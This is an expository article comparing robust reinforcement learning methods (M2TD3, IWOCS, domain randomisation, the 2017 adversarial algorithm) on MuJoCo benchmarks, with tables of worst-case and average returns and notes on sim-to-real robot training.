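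The controller maximises $\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J(K,\omega)$, where $\omega$ denotes the parameters and $\Omega$ the set they may come from. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mass-produced robot arms that need a common controller even though manufacturing errors make each arm slightly different.

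### One step for each player

The method, M2TD3, builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm that adds a second critic and other stabilising changes to DDPG. M2TD3's critic takes the physical parameters $\omega$ as an extra input, so $Q(s,a,\omega)$ predicts the return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the physics stay at $\omega$ for the rest of the episode. This removes one source of stale values, because an estimate for one $\omega$ doesn't become wrong when the adversary chooses another.

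The method keeps several guesses at the worst parameters, $\hat\omega_1,\dots,\hat\omega_N$. Every second simulator step, it estimates the return $\tilde J$ for each guess by averaging the critic's predictions over stored states, and picks the guess $k$ with the lowest estimate. It then makes two updates:

$$K\leftarrow K+\eta\nabla_K\tilde J(K,\hat\omega_k),\qquad \hat\omega_k\leftarrow\hat\omega_k-\eta\nabla_{\hat\omega_k}\tilde J(K,\hat\omega_k).$$

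The other guesses do not change. Tanabe and colleagues' printed algorithm computes the parameter step with the new controller, so the two updates alternate one to one, although the paper calls them simultaneous. Both learning rates are 0.0003, so there is no deliberate timescale separation.

They chose short turns because alternating complete turns can diverge. Their example differs from the earlier overshoot game only in scale and in which player has which role. They add that stopping each turn early would help, but a controller whose critic does not account for the physical parameters would still face a changing environment.

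### Why one guess is not enough

In the earlier wind game, the controller chose a lean $x$, and its cost in wind $w$ was $(x-w)^2$. The adversary can now choose any wind from −1 to 1, and it follows the gradient to raise the cost. If the controller starts at $x=0.5$ and the wind at $w=1$, the wind stays at 1 because any small change within the range would lower the cost. The controller moves toward 1 and settles there. Its cost is then 0 in that wind but 4 in a wind of −1, which the adversary never reaches by following the gradient.

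With a second guess at −1, the controller always responds to whichever wind is currently worse. It moves down when $x$ is above zero and up when $x$ is below, and ends close to $x=0$, where its loss under either wind is not much more than 1. No single guess could hold it there, because the worse wind changes from one to the other at $x=0$.

The worst case switched similarly when HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, trained with uncertain friction. At different times, the worst friction value on the test grid was 0.1, 0.5 or 4.0. M2TD3 trained against a guess of the worst value, which was near 0.1 or 4.0 early on and near 0.5 in the middle of training.

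Several guesses help only if they stay apart. M2TD3 uses five, and replaces a guess with a random draw from $\Omega$ in either of two cases:

- it lies within a distance of 0.1 of another guess;
- its recent share of selections as the worst guess has fallen to 5 percent or less.

The share is a moving average that changes faster after short episodes. A guess with a starting share of 20 percent that is never the worst lasts about 1,390 updates if episodes run for 1,000 steps, but about 140 if they run for 100. A short episode usually means the robot fell, so the search speeds up just after the method finds something harmful.

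The guesses also influence which physical parameters the robot trains under. For the first 100,000 steps, the program draws parameters uniformly. It then draws them near the guesses, favouring guesses that are often the worst, and narrows the spread during the first half of training. Otherwise, the critic would evaluate a guess mostly on states that the robot visits under quite different physics.

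Tanabe and colleagues tested these choices on a pendulum of uncertain mass. The worst-case return was 822 with five guesses, 577 with one and 907 with ten. Removing the 5 percent rule lowered it to 541, and removing the distance rule raised it to 907, perhaps because the 5 percent rule already removes most duplicates. The standard errors are about 90 to 145, so the evidence that five guesses are better than one is weak. The difference between ten guesses and one is clearer.

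IWOCS, the method in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024), keeps every worst case it has found and goes back to complete turns. It trains an ordinary critic to completion for one setting of the physics. It then searches for the setting where the resulting controller performs worst, trains another critic for that setting, and from then on rates each action by its lowest value under any stored critic. In the wind game, the controller first leans fully into one wind, the search finds the opposite wind, and the lower of the two values is highest at $x=0$. The ratings can only fall as critics are added, so they converge, though not necessarily to the robust value. They are also optimistic in longer tasks, because each critic assumes that the controller will later act perfectly for physics it cannot observe.

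### Worst case against average

Domain randomisation is the simplest alternative to training against an adversary. It needs no second learner or update schedule, but it maximises the average return instead of the lowest.

Tanabe and colleagues compared the methods on 19 tasks built from six MuJoCo robots, with one to three uncertain parameters each. They trained ten controllers per method for 2 to 5 million steps and ran 30 episodes at every point on a grid of parameter values. For each robot, the table shows the task with the most uncertain parameters. Each cell gives the worst-case return on the grid, then the average.

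| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | 2017 algorithm, using DDPG | Ordinary TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100 / 2,660 | −320 / 3,620 | −2,380 / −1,310 | −99 / 316 |
| HalfCheetah | 930 / 3,790 | 1,090 / 5,540 | −810 / −210 | −610 / 2,470 |
| Hopper | 284 / 850 | 210 / 1,500 | 164 / 470 | 140 / 1,150 |
| HumanoidStandup | 62,000 / 109,000 | 54,100 / 104,000 | 55,400 / 87,000 | 57,000 / 101,000 |
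| InvertedPendulum | 356 / 613 | 57 / 918 | 2 / 307 | 3 / 405 |
| Walker | 1,940 / 4,270 | 1,320 / 4,480 | 0 / 210 | 170 / 2,600 |

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had the higher average return on 13. When Tanabe and colleagues narrowed the range of friction on two robots, domain randomisation had both the higher worst-case return and the higher average. On the narrowed Hopper task, even ordinary TD3 had a worst-case return of 2,840, against 2,880 for M2TD3. If performance barely varies over the range, a worst-case method has little to gain, and the difficulty of its optimisation can outweigh that gain.

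The alternating algorithm of Pinto and colleagues did worse than ordinary training on 16 of the 19 worst-case scores. The comparison is unfair because their algorithm ran on DDPG, the older base algorithm. But a DDPG version of M2TD3 beat it on all 19 tasks, so the base algorithm doesn't fully explain its poor results. The two methods also differ in how they alternate updates, in the critic's inputs and in the number of guesses at the worst-case parameters.

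Tanabe and colleagues removed some of these differences in a further experiment, which uses five of the original 2017 tasks, where the adversary pushes on the body, and gives M2TD3 only one adversary network. They trained five controllers per method, then trained three adversaries against each finished controller and kept the lowest return that any adversary reached at regular checks during its training.

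| Robot | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomisation | 2017 algorithm, using TD3 | 2017 algorithm, using TRPO | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,200 | 11,200 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 10,700 |
| Hopper | 500 | 1,790 | 820 | 260 | 2,640 |
| InvertedPendulum | 30 | 230 | 40 | 30 | 830 |
| Swimmer | 96 | 60 | 80 | −71 | 114 |
| Walker2D | 3,740 | 3,610 | 3,110 | 140 | 4,260 |

When both used the same base algorithm, M2TD3 beat the 2017 method on every robot, so short turns and a critic that sees the adversary's action seem to help even without several guesses. Domain randomisation, which here presumably means random pushes, also beat the 2017 method on four of the five robots. Some gaps are uncertain because the standard errors are large, such as 1,250 for domain randomisation on Hopper.

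### Five methods under one protocol

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*). It has six MuJoCo robots, with parameter ranges taken from the M2TD3 paper and force limits modelled on the 2017 work. The ranges are wide. For example, Ant's torso mass is normally 0.33 but varies from 0.1 to 3.0, and HalfCheetah's friction is normally 0.4 but varies from 0.1 to 4.0. Hopper's normal torso mass of 3.53 lies outside its test range of 0.1 to 3.0, so an ordinary controller trains with a torso mass that the test never uses.

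The published comparison covers five robots with three uncertain parameters each. It includes M2TD3, domain randomisation, ordinary TD3, the 2017 algorithm and the noisy-action method of Tessler and colleagues. Every method used TD3 with the same network sizes, 5 million training steps and ten seeds. Each cell again gives the worst-case and average return over the grid.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
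|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 64,577 / 100,533 | 114 / 2,965 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
| 2017 algorithm | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 360 / 2,493 |
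| Noisy actions | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 16 / 1,501 |

Zouitine and colleagues also rescale the scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1 on every robot. The rescaled worst-case scores average 0.52 for domain randomisation, 0.33 for the 2017 algorithm and −0.58 for noisy actions. On average return, domain randomisation leads with 1.68, while the 2017 algorithm scores −0.30, below ordinary TD3. HumanoidStandup adds mostly noise to the worst-case averages, because its scores are scaled by the gap between TD3 and M2TD3, which in the worst case is less than half of either method's standard deviation between seeds.

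The 2017 algorithm beats domain randomisation in the worst case on Ant and HumanoidStandup and loses on the other three robots. (The paper's text reverses this and names HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker as the robots where the 2017 algorithm wins.) Given the spread between seeds, the 2017 algorithm's lead is clear only on Ant, and domain randomisation's lead is clear only on HalfCheetah and Walker. M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is also clear only on Ant, where domain randomisation scores almost 2,000 more on average but almost nothing at the worst grid point.

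### The same method in different hands

The two comparisons use the same parameter ranges, training length and number of seeds, so their scores should roughly agree. They do for most methods on Hopper. On Ant, however, M2TD3's worst-case return rises from 100 in the first study to 2,323 in the second, although Zouitine and colleagues used the original M2TD3 code. Ordinary TD3's average on Ant also rises, from 316 to 2,600, which suggests that the simulated robot changed between the studies, perhaps because of a newer software version.

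Even the 2017 algorithm's rank differs between the two studies. On Ant, its worst-case return was about 2,060 below domain randomisation's in the first study and 940 above it in the second. The switch from DDPG to TD3 probably explains some of this difference, but none of it comes from a better schedule. Plain alternation also came close to the newer schedules in the 2026 rerun by Wu and colleagues, which ran every method in one codebase.

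Tanabe and colleagues' TRPO version used the same base algorithm as the original paper but scored far lower. Without any disturbance, it averaged 290 on Hopper and 320 on Walker2D over five runs, while the best of the 50 controllers that Pinto and colleagues trained scored 3,590 and 5,854. An average will be lower than the best of 50, but a gap this large points to too little training or unsuitable settings. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that TRPO needed more data than their 2 million steps supplied.

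Both studies largely used the same settings for every method, but the same settings don't suit every method equally well. Training length also affects the comparison. Zouitine and colleagues found that on Walker the 2017 algorithm stabilised only toward the end of 5 million steps, while domain randomisation learned much faster. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method beat M2TD3 and domain randomisation in most environments after 1.5 million steps, less than a third as many. Vinitsky and colleagues found on HalfCheetah that domain randomisation is also sensitive to the range it draws from.

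### The same controller under different disturbances

Rankings also depend on what the test disturbs. The noisy-action controller in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite earned 10,990 on HalfCheetah and 5,170 on Walker against its own adversary, but its worst-case returns on the parameter grid were −819 and 16. It had learned to handle interference in its motor commands at normal mass and friction, which evidently did not prepare it for a heavier body or a slippery floor.

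How fast the physics may change also matters. An adversary that can pick a new mass at every time step is stronger than any real change of payload, and training against it can make a controller too cautious. Tanabe and colleagues tested M3DDPG, whose critic assumes such an adversary, on tasks with fixed parameters, and it scored below the DDPG version of M2TD3 on 17 of 19. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) adds an intermediate test, in which parameters may drift by a small amount per step, and also scores its controllers on the fixed worst case and the fixed average. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests its model-based method, *RH-UCRL*, against adversarial forces, altered actions and altered parameters. Simplified versions of the method did better against altered actions than against adversarial forces, so the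 value of a component depended on the disturbance.

Broader benchmarks have so far provided little evidence of how alternating training compares with other methods. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets designers disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment in more than 60 tasks, either at random or with an adversary. In one demonstration, a language model that read the robot's state and chose false readings did more damage to a PPO-trained Ant than uniform noise from the same range. The paper tests only one alternating method, ATLA, on two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting a block. Another method, RSC, gave steadier rewards than ATLA on both, but the results appear only as training curves. The tests moved the door and its handle, or changed the block's position and colour, whereas ATLA prepares a controller for false sensor readings. Gu and colleagues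 also usually measure the return in the original environment rather than in the worst case, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well ATLA does what it was designed for.

*RobustRLlib* (2026) is better suited to the question because it implements both the 2017 algorithm, in alternating blocks, and domain randomisation. The alternating versions use PPO and TRPO, while domain randomisation uses PPO and SAC, so only the two PPO versions allow a comparison of training methods with the same base algorithm.

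### Domain randomisation on real robots

Recent work on physical robots relies heavily on random variation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains a simulated humanoid with varied mass, friction, motor gains and command delay, and with pushes that come every one to three seconds in the hardest setting. Two fast off-policy algorithms trained the humanoid to walk under these pushes, while PPO struggled. So the strength of disturbance that a controller can train under depends on the learning algorithm as well as on how the disturbances are chosen.

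*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without any randomisation. In simulation, it survived about as often as the other policies and rode only slightly slower, at 2.6 metres per second. On the real bicycle, it caused strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately. The simulated test also had no noise or varied physics, so it could not have exposed the problem.
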